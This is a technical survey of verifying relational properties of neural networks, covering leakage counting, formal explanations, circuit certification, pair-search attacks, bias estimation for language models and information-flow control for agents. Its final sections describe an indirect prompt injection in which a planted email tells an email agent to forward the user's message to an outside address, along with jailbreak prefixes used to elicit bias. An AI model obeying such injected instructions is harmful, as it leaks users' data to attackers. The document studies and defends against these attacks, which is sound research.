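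Under another definition, an output leaks information if it identifies the input it came from. Wurm formulates this with two copies of the network whose outputs must both lie in a given set. If the verifier finds two inputs more than δ apart, the output does not determine the input to within δ. For ReLU networks, this check is in the same complexity class as noninterference. However, such a pair is weak evidence of privacy, because the two inputs may contain the same secret and differ only in their public parts.

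### Estimating leakage by counting

A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't show how often the output depends on a feature. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) estimates the number of inputs for which changing a sensitive feature changes the prediction. Its tool, NPAQ, handles binarized networks, in which every weight is 1 or −1 and each neuron applies a step function. A logical formula can describe two runs of such a network exactly, and each solution is one input for which the prediction changes.

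Exact counting is too hard in general, so NPAQ uses an approximate counter. Random hash functions divide the solutions into groups of roughly equal size. A SAT solver lists the solutions in one small group, and the counter multiplies that count by the number of groups. The estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count with a probability that the user chooses. For example, if ε is 0.1 and the true count is 1,000, the estimate lies between 909 and 1,100 with that probability.

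One of the paper's formulas counts the inputs for which the prediction stays the same. If 99.9% of inputs meet that condition, a 10% error in the count hides the exceptions. Two other formulas count the changes from high to low and from low to high, so the same relative error applies to the rare cases themselves. Comparing these two counts also shows which group the network favours.

Baluta and colleagues tested 84 networks with between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters, trained on handwritten digits and income data. From these they produced 1,056 formulas about robustness, planted triggers and fairness, and NPAQ solved 97.1% of them within 24 hours each. The largest network is far bigger than those Libra analysed in full, but their binarized weights make these networks much simpler to encode. NPAQ counts all inputs as equally likely, including combinations of features that no real person has.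 Baluta and colleagues leave other probability distributions to future work.

If the system's output is random, the probability of a leak can differ from one prompt to the next. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) distinguishes finding one prompt that leaks from certifying that the leak probability is below a bound for every prompt in a declared domain. Bounding the average over all prompts would not give the second guarantee, because a few prompts could still leak almost every time.

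### Features that can vary without changing a decision

Formal explanations apply the same idea to a single decision. An explanation for an input x is a set of features such that, if they keep their values, the class stays the same however the other features vary within a permitted region. The other features correspond to the secret. As in local robustness, the verifier has to bound only one run.

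Most methods free one feature at a time and call a verifier at each step. Freeing several features because each passed a separate check is unsound. Suppose a network rejects an application when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5, where both features lie between 0 and 1 and are 0 for this applicant. Varying either feature alone cannot cause a rejection, but varying both can, because their sum can reach 2.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh et al., 2026) uses linear bounds to free many features at once. The bounds give the most each feature could reduce the predicted class's lead. If these amounts add up to less than the available lead, all the features can vary together. In the example, the lead is 1.5 and each feature could reduce it by up to 1, so only one can be free. Choosing the largest set of features to free is a knapsack problem with one constraint for each wrong class.

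After freeing a group of features, FAME recomputes the bounds and tries to free more, then tests the remaining features individually. Its explanations were smaller than those of VERIX+, the leading earlier method, and took less time to compute. Boumazouza and colleagues also obtained explanations for a residual network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, where exact methods take too long.

An explanation does not prove that the network ignores the features left out of it. In the example, fixing either x₁ or x₂ alone is enough, so each feature is missing from one valid explanation. The permitted region may also be small, so a pixel that can change by 1% without affecting the decision might still affect the decision if it turned black.

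Finding the smallest explanation is harder than checking one because it mixes "there exists" with "for all", as trigger detection does. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that add up the outputs of smaller networks that each receive only a few features. If each small network receives a single feature, the number of verifier calls grows only linearly. The problem becomes Σ₂P-hard once the small networks can combine even a fixed number of features.

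To make the problem manageable, Refaeli and colleagues let each small network choose its own value for a shared free feature. This is sound but can reject valid explanations. In their example, two small networks share a free feature that is either 0 or 1. Their outputs are −2 and 3 when it is 0, and 3 and −2 when it is 1, so the total is always 1. If each network chooses separately, both can output −2, and the total appears to fall to −4. Interval analysis of ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) − s loses precision for the same reason, because it treats each term as if it had its own s. In tests on nine benchmarks, their method still found much smaller explanations than the usual one-at-a-time method, often in less time.

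### Comparing a circuit with its full model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour through its internal parts. A circuit is a subset of these parts that supposedly produces a given behaviour by itself. The usual test replaces all the other parts with constants and compares the circuit's outputs with the full network's on sample inputs, but agreement on these samples does not guarantee agreement on other inputs.

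Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, place a copy of the circuit beside the full model and connect both to the same input z. A verifier then has to prove

‖circuit(z) − model(z)‖ ≤ δ

for every z in a region around the sample inputs. This is a comparison of two networks, like the equivalence check for noninterference, but with a tolerance.

Because the choice of constants can be arbitrary, a second encoding takes the values of the parts outside the circuit from the full model's run on an input z. The circuit itself runs on a sample input x, and its output must stay within δ of the model's output on x for every z in the region. This is noninterference with a tolerance, where the values from outside the circuit are the secret.

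A search for small circuits usually removes one part at a time and keeps the removal if the proof still succeeds. This can miss a smaller circuit, as it does for the network N(p, s) when the circuit must match the model exactly and removed parts are set to zero. Removing any one of the three terms with s changes the output, so the search keeps all three, even though removing them together leaves ReLU(p), which is exactly the same function as N. Hadad and colleagues make the same point with a logical circuit whose parts cancel in pairs. They therefore distinguish between circuits where no single part can be removed and circuits where no group of parts can be removed, and they give algorithms that differ in their guarantees and in how much computation they need.

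They ran the method with α,β-CROWN on image classifiers that are standard in verification research. It produced circuits with certified agreement over whole regions, whereas tiny changes to the input could break the agreement of circuits chosen by sampling. The certificate covers only the chosen regions and δ, and it shows only that the circuit is sufficient to reproduce the output. As with explanations, a different set of parts may also be sufficient.

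## Searching for pairs of inputs that break a property

When a verifier returns "unknown", either the property is false or the bounds are too loose to prove it. A counterexample shows that the property is false. For a relational property, a counterexample is a pair of inputs, and neither has to resemble anything in the dataset.

An ordinary attack on a classifier starts from a labelled image and searches within ε of it for an input that the classifier mislabels. Hu, Shah and colleagues (2019) point out in *Global Adversarial Attacks for Assessing Deep Learning Robustness* that such attacks explore only the neighbourhoods of known images and need the correct label. A search over pairs needs no label because it compares the network's outputs on the two inputs with each other.

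The worst pairs can be far from the data. VHAGaR found inputs where a 9 × 9 black square changed the 550-neuron digit classifier's prediction, even though the classifier was more confident than it was on real digits. When Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tried the square on 70,000 images from the dataset instead, the highest confidence margin it overturned was a quarter as large.

### Gradient search over two inputs

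The search needs a loss, a number that rises as the pair comes closer to a violation. For global robustness, the signed difference N(x) − N(x′) will do. The search then works as follows:

1. Choose a starting pair.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss for each input, and move every coordinate a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss. A coordinate with a gradient of zero stays where it is.
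3. Project the pair back onto the constraints. Any coordinate outside the region Ω returns to its edge. If the inputs differ by more than ε in some coordinate, both move towards each other by half the excess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, keep the best pair, and restart from somewhere else.

The three-ReLU network from the section on integer programming is small enough to do this by hand. It computes

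a₁ = x₁ + 0.5x₂, a₂ = −0.5x₁ + x₂, output = ReLU(ReLU(a₁) − ReLU(a₂))

for inputs between −1 and 1. Let ε be 0.1, δ be 0.18 and the step size 0.04. Both runs start at (0.55, 0.55), where all three ReLUs are active and the output is 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. The gradient of the loss is (1.5, −0.5) for x and (−1.5, 0.5) for x′.

| | x | x′ | Output difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.55, 0.55) | (0.55, 0.55) | 0 |
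| After step 1 | (0.59, 0.51) | (0.51, 0.59) | 0.63 − 0.47 = 0.16 |
| Step 2, before projection | (0.63, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.63) | Not allowed, inputs 0.16 apart |
| Step 2, after projection | (0.60, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.60) | 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20 |

The second step breaks the property. It also reaches the true maximum of 0.2.

Using the signed difference avoids a problem with the squared loss (N(x) − N(x′))², which treats both directions alike. The gradient of the square contains the factor N(x) − N(x′), which is zero when the two runs start out identical, so neither input moves. The absolute value has a kink at the same point, where software usually returns a gradient of zero. Adding a small random offset to one input normally solves the problem.

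Even with the signed difference, the result depends on the starting point. While both inputs lie in the same linear piece of the network, their gradients are equal and opposite, so the inputs move apart but their midpoint stays fixed. From (0.6, 0.1), where the second ReLU is inactive, the search stops at 0.15. Near (−0.5, −0.5), the output is zero everywhere, so there is no gradient to follow and a small offset does not help.

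Apart from starts near the borders between pieces, about 60% of the input square is flat in this way, 25% leads to 0.15, and 15% leads to 0.2. With 20 random starts, the chance that none falls in that 15% is about 4%.

### Pairs that travel away from the data

Hu and colleagues hold one input fixed, move the other for 30 steps within ε of it, and then swap the roles. Each turn begins with a random offset. The loss pushes the moving input out of the class that the network gives to the fixed one. While both inputs have the same class, each turn lowers the network's confidence in that class, so the pair moves towards a decision boundary.

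They ran 100 rounds from each of 100 test images, with ε = 0.1 for digits and 0.005 for photographs, and counted how many of the resulting 10,000 pairs had different classes. The hardened networks had been through adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data.

| Network | Successful attacks on given images | Successful pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 29.59% | 99.94% |
| Digits, hardened | 3.88% | 99.50% |
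| Photographs | 43.92% | 99.71% |
| Photographs, hardened | 21.19% | 98.26% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training gives little or no defence against pair search. But the two columns measure different things. An attack on a given image has to succeed near that image. Each round of the pair search continues from the last, so a pair that has reached a boundary between classes can succeed repeatedly, and every classifier that uses more than one class has such pairs.

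The size of the loss is better evidence that many of the pairs are more than near-ties at a boundary. The loss averaged 8.61 on the hardened digit classifier. If this is the usual cross-entropy loss, a value that high means one run gives the other run's class a probability of about 0.02%. Some searches also ended at images that a person might read as a different digit from the one at the start.

Gradient search can still get stuck at a local maximum. Hu and colleagues' other method starts with rounds of gradient search, then repeatedly samples 59 nearby pairs and randomly accepts or rejects the one with the highest loss. It ended with a higher loss than gradient search for at least 67 of 100 starts in seven of eight comparisons, but for only 12 in the eighth.

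### How VHAGaR's attack helps its solver

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen use gradient search to speed up a proof. For a class c and a wrong class t, VHAGaR's integer program looks for the largest margin that a perturbation can overturn. The attack first looks for good answers to the same question:

1. It takes the dataset and an equal number of random images, ranks those that the network assigns to c by their margin, and picks 10,000 at even intervals. The best margin is unknown, but some of these images should start close to it.
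2. It adjusts all 10,000 images and their perturbations together. The loss rewards a high margin for c on each image and a lead for t on its perturbed version. The reward for t stops growing once t is slightly ahead, because a larger lead would not help.
3. It passes the highest margin among the successful pairs to the solver as a lower bound. The solver can then skip any part of the search that cannot beat it.
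4. It checks which ReLUs are active in the successful pairs. If more than 95% of the pairs agree on a ReLU, the solver receives that state as a hint for the corresponding binary variable.

The solver does not have to follow a hint, so a bad hint wastes time but cannot make the answer wrong. The lower bound is also valid, because it comes from an actual pair of inputs.

In a small example, the attack starts from six images with margins of 1 to 6, and the perturbation blackens one pixel. All six end at the optimal margin of 2, and those that started closest to it reach it first.

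On average, the attack gave the solver its first useful lower bound 6.7 times sooner, and that bound was 1.2 times higher. Total running time fell by less, a factor of 1.7, because the solver still had to prove that no better pair existed. For one brightness change on the 550-neuron network, the first bound was 36% after 0.7 minutes with the attack and 31% after 6.5 minutes without it, while the whole run took 44 minutes with the attack and 53 without it.

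### Checking a candidate and bracketing the answer

Gradient search evaluates the real network at every step, so it computes the true outputs of each pair. A verifier that approximates the network may return a pair that breaks the property only in the approximation. In the three-ReLU network, the linear program with difference bounds allows an output difference of 0.275. For δ = 0.25 it would report a violation, although the true outputs of a pair never differ by more than 0.2.

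Fukuda and colleagues describe the remedy, which is to run the network on both inputs. The pair is a counterexample if both inputs lie in Ω, they are at most ε apart, and their outputs differ by more than δ. The result of this check does not depend on whether the verifier is correct. If the pair is not a counterexample, the property remains undecided.

TwoSafe runs this check on every candidate. To make candidates more likely to pass, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues have the linear program maximize the score of the conflicting class in the second run.

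A confirmed pair is useful even if it does not break the chosen δ, because its output difference is a lower bound on the smallest δ that holds. A proof gives an upper bound. For the three-ReLU network, the search from (0.6, 0.1) gives a lower bound of 0.15, and the linear program gives an upper bound of 0.275. Starting the search from a better point raises the lower bound to 0.2, and the exact integer program reduces the upper bound to 0.2.

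For larger networks, a gap often remains between the proved bound and the change that an attack finds. On GROCET's largest image classifier, the bound was hundreds of times as large as the change found. It is unclear from a wide gap alone whether the search was weak or the bound was loose.

### Constructing a universal perturbation

For a universal perturbation, the images are fixed and the search varies only u. The simplest method adds up the losses of all images under the same u, follows the gradient of the total, and clips u to the permitted range after each step. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' original 2017 method goes through the images one by one instead. Whenever the current u does not change an image's class, the method looks for the smallest addition that does, adds it to u and clips the result. It repeats this until u changes the class of enough images.

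In the earlier example, three images have margins of 0.05 + u, 0.05 − u and 0.02 + 0.5u, with u between −0.1 and 0.1. Their sum falls as u falls, so the search lowers u to −0.1 and finds the worst case, in which the first and third images fail.

With only the first two images, the gradients cancel and the search never leaves u = 0. To leave it, the search needs both a random offset and a loss that gives more weight to the image closer to failing, as cross-entropy does. The offset alone is not enough because the sum of the two margins is the same everywhere. With both, the search moves to one end of the range and makes one image fail.

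The accuracy under the best u found is an upper limit on the worst-case accuracy for those images, and a certificate gives a lower limit. The two limits can be very far apart, as they were for the network that Zeng and colleagues could barely certify but whose accuracy hardly fell under attack. To find out whether u also works on other images, the attacker has to test it on images that weren't used to construct it.

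### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing only requires running the system, so testers can use it when a system is too large to verify or its owners do not give them access to gradients. Tsong Yueh Chen and colleagues proposed it in 1998 for programs whose correct output is hard to know. A tester who does not know the sine of 1.7 can still check that a program returns the same value for 1.7 and π − 1.7, up to rounding.

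The tester takes an existing input, changes it in a way that should have a known effect on the output, runs the system on both versions and compares the results. The lender could do this with real applications by reversing the illness flag. For a driving system, the tester could add light fog to a camera image and check that the steering angle hardly changes.

The relation being tested must be one the network should satisfy. A digit classifier should change its answer when a picture of a 6 is turned upside down, so requiring the same answer under every rotation would produce false alarms. A violation of a correct relation is often more useful when it occurs on a realistic input than on noise.

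Random tests seldom find rare violations, so testers also use search. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes FalsifyAI, a tool for control systems with neural controllers. It uses coverage measures to choose starting inputs, then applies hill climbing or a similar local search to lower a score that becomes negative when the system violates its specification. FalsifyAI tests single runs, but the same kind of gradient-free search could be applied to pairs of inputs with the score δ − |N(x) − N(x′)|.

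### When the search finds nothing

Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that a test covers one input, not the whole permitted set. A relational test covers one pair. If the lender draws 10,000 applications at random and reversing the flag never changes the score, it can say with 95% confidence that the flag affects fewer than 0.03% of such applications, but it cannot rule out an effect entirely. A failed gradient search does not provide even this kind of limit, because the pairs it visits are not a random sample of real inputs.

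A defence may survive an attack only because the attack was unsuitable. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examines a defence that relies on two checks, on the assumption that no adversarial input can pass both. Its attack creates a high-confidence adversarial image, then uses binary search to reduce the perturbation until the image passes both checks. This reduced the defended classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% without triggering either check.

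Only a complete search can show that no violating pair exists. *SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) builds one into training. The method keeps a network's internal values between the outputs of two much simpler models, so an integer program can search for a violating pair without encoding the complex part of the network. If the solver neither finds a pair nor proves that none exists, the method doubles its time limit, up to a maximum. Each pair found adds a penalty that pushes the weights towards satisfying the property.

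Training can use any violating pair, but the guarantee requires at least one search that runs to completion. Francobaldi and colleagues completed such a search for every network in their experiments on monotonicity, global robustness and fairness. Training for the guarantee reduced accuracy somewhat. For recognising handwritten zeros, with pixel changes of up to 0.1, accuracy on unperturbed images was 95.87%, compared with 99.60% for a network trained without the requirement. Part of the loss may come from spurious pairs, because the simplified search can find violations that the full network does not have, and training then removes those as well. If the solver reaches its time limit without an answer, they still obtain a proven upper bound on the size of any remaining violation.

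## Recurrent networks, language models and agents

The networks in the previous sections take an input of fixed size and compute each neuron once. A recurrent network processes a sequence step by step, a language model also generates one, and an agent acts on its language model's output. Researchers have proved relational properties of small recurrent networks. For language models, they estimate from samples how often a property holds, or they design the system around the model to enforce it.

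### Two recurrent networks on the same sequence

A simple recurrent network has a hidden state h that carries information from one step to the next:

h(t) = tanh(a(t)), a(t) = Wh(t − 1) + Vx(t) + b

Here x(t) is the input at step t. The weights are the same at every step, so a network that reads T steps is equivalent to a feed-forward network with T copies of one layer. Two runs on sequences of equal length therefore go through the same layers in the same order.

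Mohammadinejad, Paulsen and colleagues (2020), in *DiffRNN*, extended ReluDiff's method to recurrent networks. The task is again to prove that a network with rounded weights W and V gives nearly the same output as the original with weights W′ and V′. Both read the same sequence, and the difference before the tanh is

Δa(t) = WΔh(t − 1) + (W − W′)h′(t − 1) + (V − V′)x(t)

For one network reading two different sequences, the last two terms would be replaced by VΔx(t). Mohammadinejad and colleagues tested only pairs of networks.

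For the tanh step, DiffRNN has to bound tanh(a′ + d) − tanh(a′), where d is the difference between the two inputs. For a fixed positive d, this expression is largest at a′ = −d/2, where the inputs are symmetric around zero, and it falls steadily on either side. DiffRNN therefore only has to check this point and the ends of the range of a′. In one example, DiffRNN compares a network with two hidden neurons, run for two steps, with a copy whose weights are rounded to whole numbers. It bounds the output difference between −0.34 and 0.54. POPQORN, a verifier for single recurrent networks, gives bounds of −1.91 and 1.93 when the two networks are joined into one.

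LSTMs are recurrent networks that multiply parts of their state by gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much information the network retains. The difference between two such products depends on four unknowns. DiffRNN searches numerically for the minimum and maximum of this difference, then checks these bounds with a solver called dReal, widening them if necessary until dReal confirms them.

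The table shows results for weights rounded from 32 to 16 bits. Every input could vary by 1% of its range around a test example, and there were 100 problems for each network.

| Data and network | Steps × neurons | Tolerance | Proved by DiffRNN | Proved by POPQORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, simple | 4 × 128 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Digits, simple | 7 × 32 | 1 | 57 | 0 |
| Digits, simple | 14 × 8 | 1 | 50 | 15 |
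| Activities, simple | 11 × 8 | 2 | 100 | 62 |
| Activities, LSTM | 11 × 8 | 0.1 | 100 | 0 |

Neither tool proved anything for three LSTMs that classify digits in 4, 7 and 14 steps. Mohammadinejad and colleagues report that DiffRNN gives tight bounds only for networks with one recurrent layer and at most 20 steps.

### Why bounds loosen along a sequence

On the digit LSTMs, DiffRNN's difference bounds started to loosen after two steps. A state with two neurons is enough to show how this can happen:

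h₁(t) = tanh(0.7h₁(t − 1) − 0.7h₂(t − 1))  
h₂(t) = tanh(0.7h₁(t − 1) + 0.7h₂(t − 1))

Suppose two runs start 0.01 apart in both neurons. If we plot the two differences as a point in the plane, the weights rotate it by 45 degrees and move it 1% closer to the origin. Since tanh never enlarges a difference, neither difference can ever exceed 0.015.

DiffRNN stores each difference as an interval, which ignores how the two differences are related. After one step, the bound is 0.7 · 0.01 + 0.7 · 0.01 = 0.014, and it keeps growing by up to 40% per step. If the neurons can take any value between −1 and 1, the bound reaches 0.29 after 10 steps and 1.6 after 20. Two tanh outputs can never differ by more than 2, so by then the bound is almost useless. Substituting linear bounds back to the inputs, as RaVeN does, would reduce this loss of precision, but every tanh would still add error at every step.

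Transformers, the networks behind most language models, process all positions of a text together and connect them through attention. For each pair of positions, attention multiplies numbers from one position (the query) by numbers from the other (the key) and adds the products to get a score. Softmax turns the scores into weights, which then multiply a third set of numbers. For a single query number q and key number k, the difference between two runs is

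Δ(qk) = kΔq + q′Δk

A feed-forward layer multiplies the differences by fixed weights, but in attention the multipliers are uncertain too. If q and k lie between 2 and 3 and each can differ by 0.1 between the runs, their product can differ by 0.59. A change of 0.59 in one score can multiply that position's weight relative to the others by 1.8. Real scores are sums of many such products, and the model repeats the calculation in every layer. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* that verifiers lose so much precision on large models that their results are inconclusive. Verifiers also need the model weights, which the owners of many models do not publish.

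Texts of different lengths bring back the alignment problem that feed-forward networks avoid. "No history of illness" has one word more than "history of illness", so step t on the shorter text corresponds to step t + 1 on the longer one. A verifier could let one run skip a step, as it can with programs, but the extra word has already changed the hidden state. In a transformer, later positions also attend to the extra word.

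Aligning two runs is even harder when a language model generates text. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Once two runs produce different tokens, they continue from different texts and may stop at different lengths.

### When the same prompt gives different answers

Language models usually sample each token from probabilities that the network computes, so the same prompt can produce two different answers. Noninterference in its original form therefore fails even when there is no secret.

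Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.6 whether or not the prompt mentions an illness. Two independent answers, one to each version of the prompt, differ 48% of the time. If mentioning the illness lowers the probability to 0.5, the answers differ 50% of the time, so comparing single answers hardly reveals the effect.

One solution is to give both runs the same random numbers. If the model draws a number u between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" when u is below the probability of "yes", the two answers never differ in the first case and differ 10% of the time in the second. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) applies this idea to whole texts and uses it to detect bias. Even then, a difference may not be caused by the changed attribute, because harmless rewording can also change a model's output. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore uses paraphrases as a baseline.

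The other solution is to compare probabilities instead of answers. Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, use this version, called probabilistic noninterference. For a public input p and two secrets s and s′, it requires

Pr[N(p, s) ∈ O] = Pr[N(p, s′) ∈ O] for every set of outputs O

This is weaker than requiring equal answers for equal random numbers. For one secret, a model could answer "yes" when u is below 0.5, and for the other, when u is at least 0.5. With the same u, the two answers always differ, but an observer who cannot see u learns nothing about the secret from the answer.

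Always choosing the most probable token removes deliberate randomness, but the output can still vary because computers round sums, so the order of addition can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice leaves it unchanged, while adding 2 gives 16,777,218. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The effect is tiny, but it can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks higher, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

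The answer then depends on both the prompt and the batch, so a relational property has to state whether both runs share the same batch conditions. Strictly speaking, noninterference between users also fails, because one user's request can change another user's answer. Routines that add numbers in the same order for every batch size avoid the problem but are usually somewhat slower.

### Estimating bias from a sample of prompts

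Chaudhary and colleagues do not try to prove that a language model is free of bias for every prompt. They estimate how often it gives unbiased answers to prompts from a chosen distribution:

1. They take two prompts that differ only in a sensitive attribute. For example, both ask the model to complete a sentence about a profession, once for a man and once for a woman.
2. They draw a random prefix and put it in front of both prompts.
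3. The model answers each prompt separately.
4. A bias detector compares the answers and returns "biased" or "unbiased".
5. They repeat this for 50 prefixes and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the probability of "unbiased".

They use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is valid for any sample size. If all 50 results are unbiased, the lower limit is the probability p at which 50 unbiased results in a row would have a 2.5% chance. Solving p⁵⁰ = 0.025 gives p = 0.929, so the interval runs from 92.9% to 100%. With 45 unbiased results, it runs from 78.2% to 96.7%. A lower limit of 99.9% would require about 3,700 samples, all unbiased.

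The prefixes were random tokens or mixtures of jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get around a model's safety training. For models whose internals were accessible, a third kind of prefix added noise to a jailbreak's numerical representation. The table gives the average intervals for 250 pairs of prompts about professions.

| Model | Random tokens | Mixtures of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 92–100% | 22–42% |
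| GPT-3.5 | 92–100% | 44–67% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 92–100% | 60–83% |
| GPT-4 | 92–100% | 80–96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93–100% | 92–100% |

A certificate for one distribution of prompts gives no guarantee for another. With random tokens, Mistral-7B looks as good as GPT-4, but with jailbreaks it usually gives biased answers. Even within one distribution, a prefix that occurs once in a million draws could produce bias every time without affecting the interval, and an attacker could choose that prefix.

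The result also depends on the detector, which agreed with human judgement in 76% of cases in the test on professions. Refusing to answer both prompts counts as unbiased. Each interval has up to a 5% chance of missing the true value, so about 12 of the 250 intervals for a model could be wrong.

The method needs only the model's answers, so it works for models of any size, and one certificate usually takes a minute or two. *Lumos* (2025) lets users write such tests as short programs. In one example, generated by Claude, a model completes the same sentence for a male and a female engineer after a randomly assembled prefix. If all 1,000 of the program's samples were unbiased, the lower limit on the probability of an unbiased answer would be 99.6%.

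### Combining averages with worst cases

Some requirements need both an average and a worst case. The designer of a login program, for example, may want to limit an attacker's chance of success with the best possible guess, averaged over all users. Ahmadian and Torfah (2026), in *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties*, introduce a logic for such requirements. It replaces "for all runs" with operations such as the maximum or the average over runs. For the login program, the quantity to limit is

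max over guesses g of the average over users of [1 if g is the user's password, otherwise 0]

If 3% of users have the most common password, the value is 0.03.

Ahmadian and Torfah check such formulas by running the system many times. For an average of values between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an error greater than t to 2·exp(−2nt²) after n independent runs, so 738 runs are enough to keep the error within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If the formula maximises over 100 guesses, estimating each one this precisely takes 73,800 runs in total, and more if the 95% confidence must apply to all the estimates together.

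When there are too many guesses to try, the largest value in the sample may be well below the true maximum. Ahmadian and Torfah use extreme value theory to estimate the maximum from the largest values observed. This requires assumptions about how rare extreme values are, whereas Hoeffding's inequality needs only independent runs and known limits on the values.

Their formula for probabilistic noninterference needs a correction. As printed, it takes two runs with the same public input and compares the probability of the first run's output with that of the second run's output, both averaged over all secrets. A program that prints a secret bit passes this test if 0 and 1 are equally likely, because each output has a probability of one half. The formula should instead compare the probability of the same output in both runs, with each run's secret held fixed.

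### Separating training data by access rights

Developers can also avoid having to verify the trained network by building noninterference into the system. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan et al., 2023) considers a company that trains a coding assistant on all its projects, although each employee is allowed to see only some of them. The secret is the training data. If two training sets agree on everything an employee is allowed to see, the resulting models must give that employee the same probabilities for every output.

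Training a model for every possible combination of access rights would guarantee this, but 20 projects have more than a million combinations. Tiwari and colleagues instead train a small module, called an expert, for each project. When an employee asks a question, the system combines the most relevant experts among those the employee may use. The selection must also ignore the other projects, because if the company trained the selector on all its data, the choice of experts could reveal something about projects the employee may not see.

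In tests with the language models GPT-2 and OPT, the design improved perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by 38% for ordinary text and by 44% to 62% for code, compared with training only on public data. With several experts running in parallel, answers took at most 1.9% longer.

Wutschitz and colleagues found retrieval more practical than training a separate model for each user. A model trained on public data looks up private documents only when a task requires them, and the system searches only documents that all current users may read. If Alice and Charlie are writing a report together, the assistant can use only documents that both may read. Changing someone's access rights requires no retraining.

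### How labels protect an email agent

An agent is a language model that can call tools, for example to read and send email. Suppose a user asks it to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One email contains an attacker's instruction to forward the user's latest message to an outside address. The model receives the request and the emails as one text, so it may follow the attacker's instruction. This attack is called indirect prompt injection.

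In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) use this example to introduce FIDES, which labels all data with whether it is trusted and who may read it. Data derived from several sources is trusted only if all of them are, and only people who may read every source may read the result.

Labels alone stop the attack, but they also stop the task. As soon as the model reads the untrusted emails, everything it writes becomes untrusted, and the policy allows it to send email only when the decision is trusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding the emails from the model that plans the actions:

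1. The planning model reads the user's request and calls the email tool. FIDES stores the untrusted emails in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
2. The planner asks a second model to summarise the variable. This model has no access to tools, and its answer goes into another untrusted variable.
3. The planner calls the sending tool with the manager's address and the name of the second variable. Both the decision to send and the address come from the user's request, so they are trusted.
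4. FIDES checks the policy, inserts the summary and sends the message.

The attacker's instruction reaches only the second model, which cannot send anything. The instruction can still spoil the summary, for example by making it empty. To prevent this, the policy would have to require the message text to be trusted too, which would block the summary. A separate policy can require that every recipient is allowed to read the emails that were summarized.

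Other tasks depend on what the emails say. If the user wants a calendar entry whenever someone asks for a meeting, the planner's actions must depend on whether anyone did. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no and pass it to the planner. An attacker may be able to change that answer, but cannot use a single bit to send the planner an instruction to forward a message.

### What the guarantee covers

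Costa and colleagues show that tracking labels can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let g be the combined effect of a particular sequence of tool calls on the stored data. Explicit secrecy requires that if two sets of stored data d₁ and d₂ have the same public part, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) do too.

Noninterference is stricter than explicit secrecy because it allows the sequence of calls to differ between runs. Suppose an agent checks a private calendar and publicly posts "out of office" if it finds a medical appointment. The post satisfies explicit secrecy because its words are always the same. But it violates noninterference because whether it appears depends on the appointment. Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive for agents, because it would essentially forbid public actions after any tool call that may have read a secret.

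The argument is about the software that checks the calls, so it applies to language models of any size. It assumes that the model is deterministic, the labels are correct and the tools are trustworthy. Even if a model samples its tokens, the same argument applies for each fixed choice of random numbers, and the software checks every call whichever tokens the model chooses.

### The cost in completed tasks

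The AgentDojo benchmark contains 97 tasks in four simulated settings, along with prompt injection attacks. Costa and colleagues recorded 152 successful attacks on an unprotected agent that used GPT-4o. With policy checks, no attack broke the policies. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

| Setting | No protection | Policy checks only | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
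| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Some of the loss is due to the language model. On travel tasks, GPT-4o often handled the variables badly, and replacing it with the reasoning model o1 raised FIDES's score from 41% to 68%. But a better model cannot remove all of the loss, because many banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, and the policy cannot distinguish these instructions from an attack.

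Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such comparisons treat the unprotected agent as free to act, while real agents often ask a person to approve important actions. With labels, the agent needs approval only when an action would break the policy. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES but also gives the planner information about the labels and policies. It can ask the user to declare a piece of data trustworthy, so an email with ten tasks may need one approval instead of ten. On AgentDojo, PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help and cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. An approved email can direct the planner, so the protection then depends on the user's judgement.

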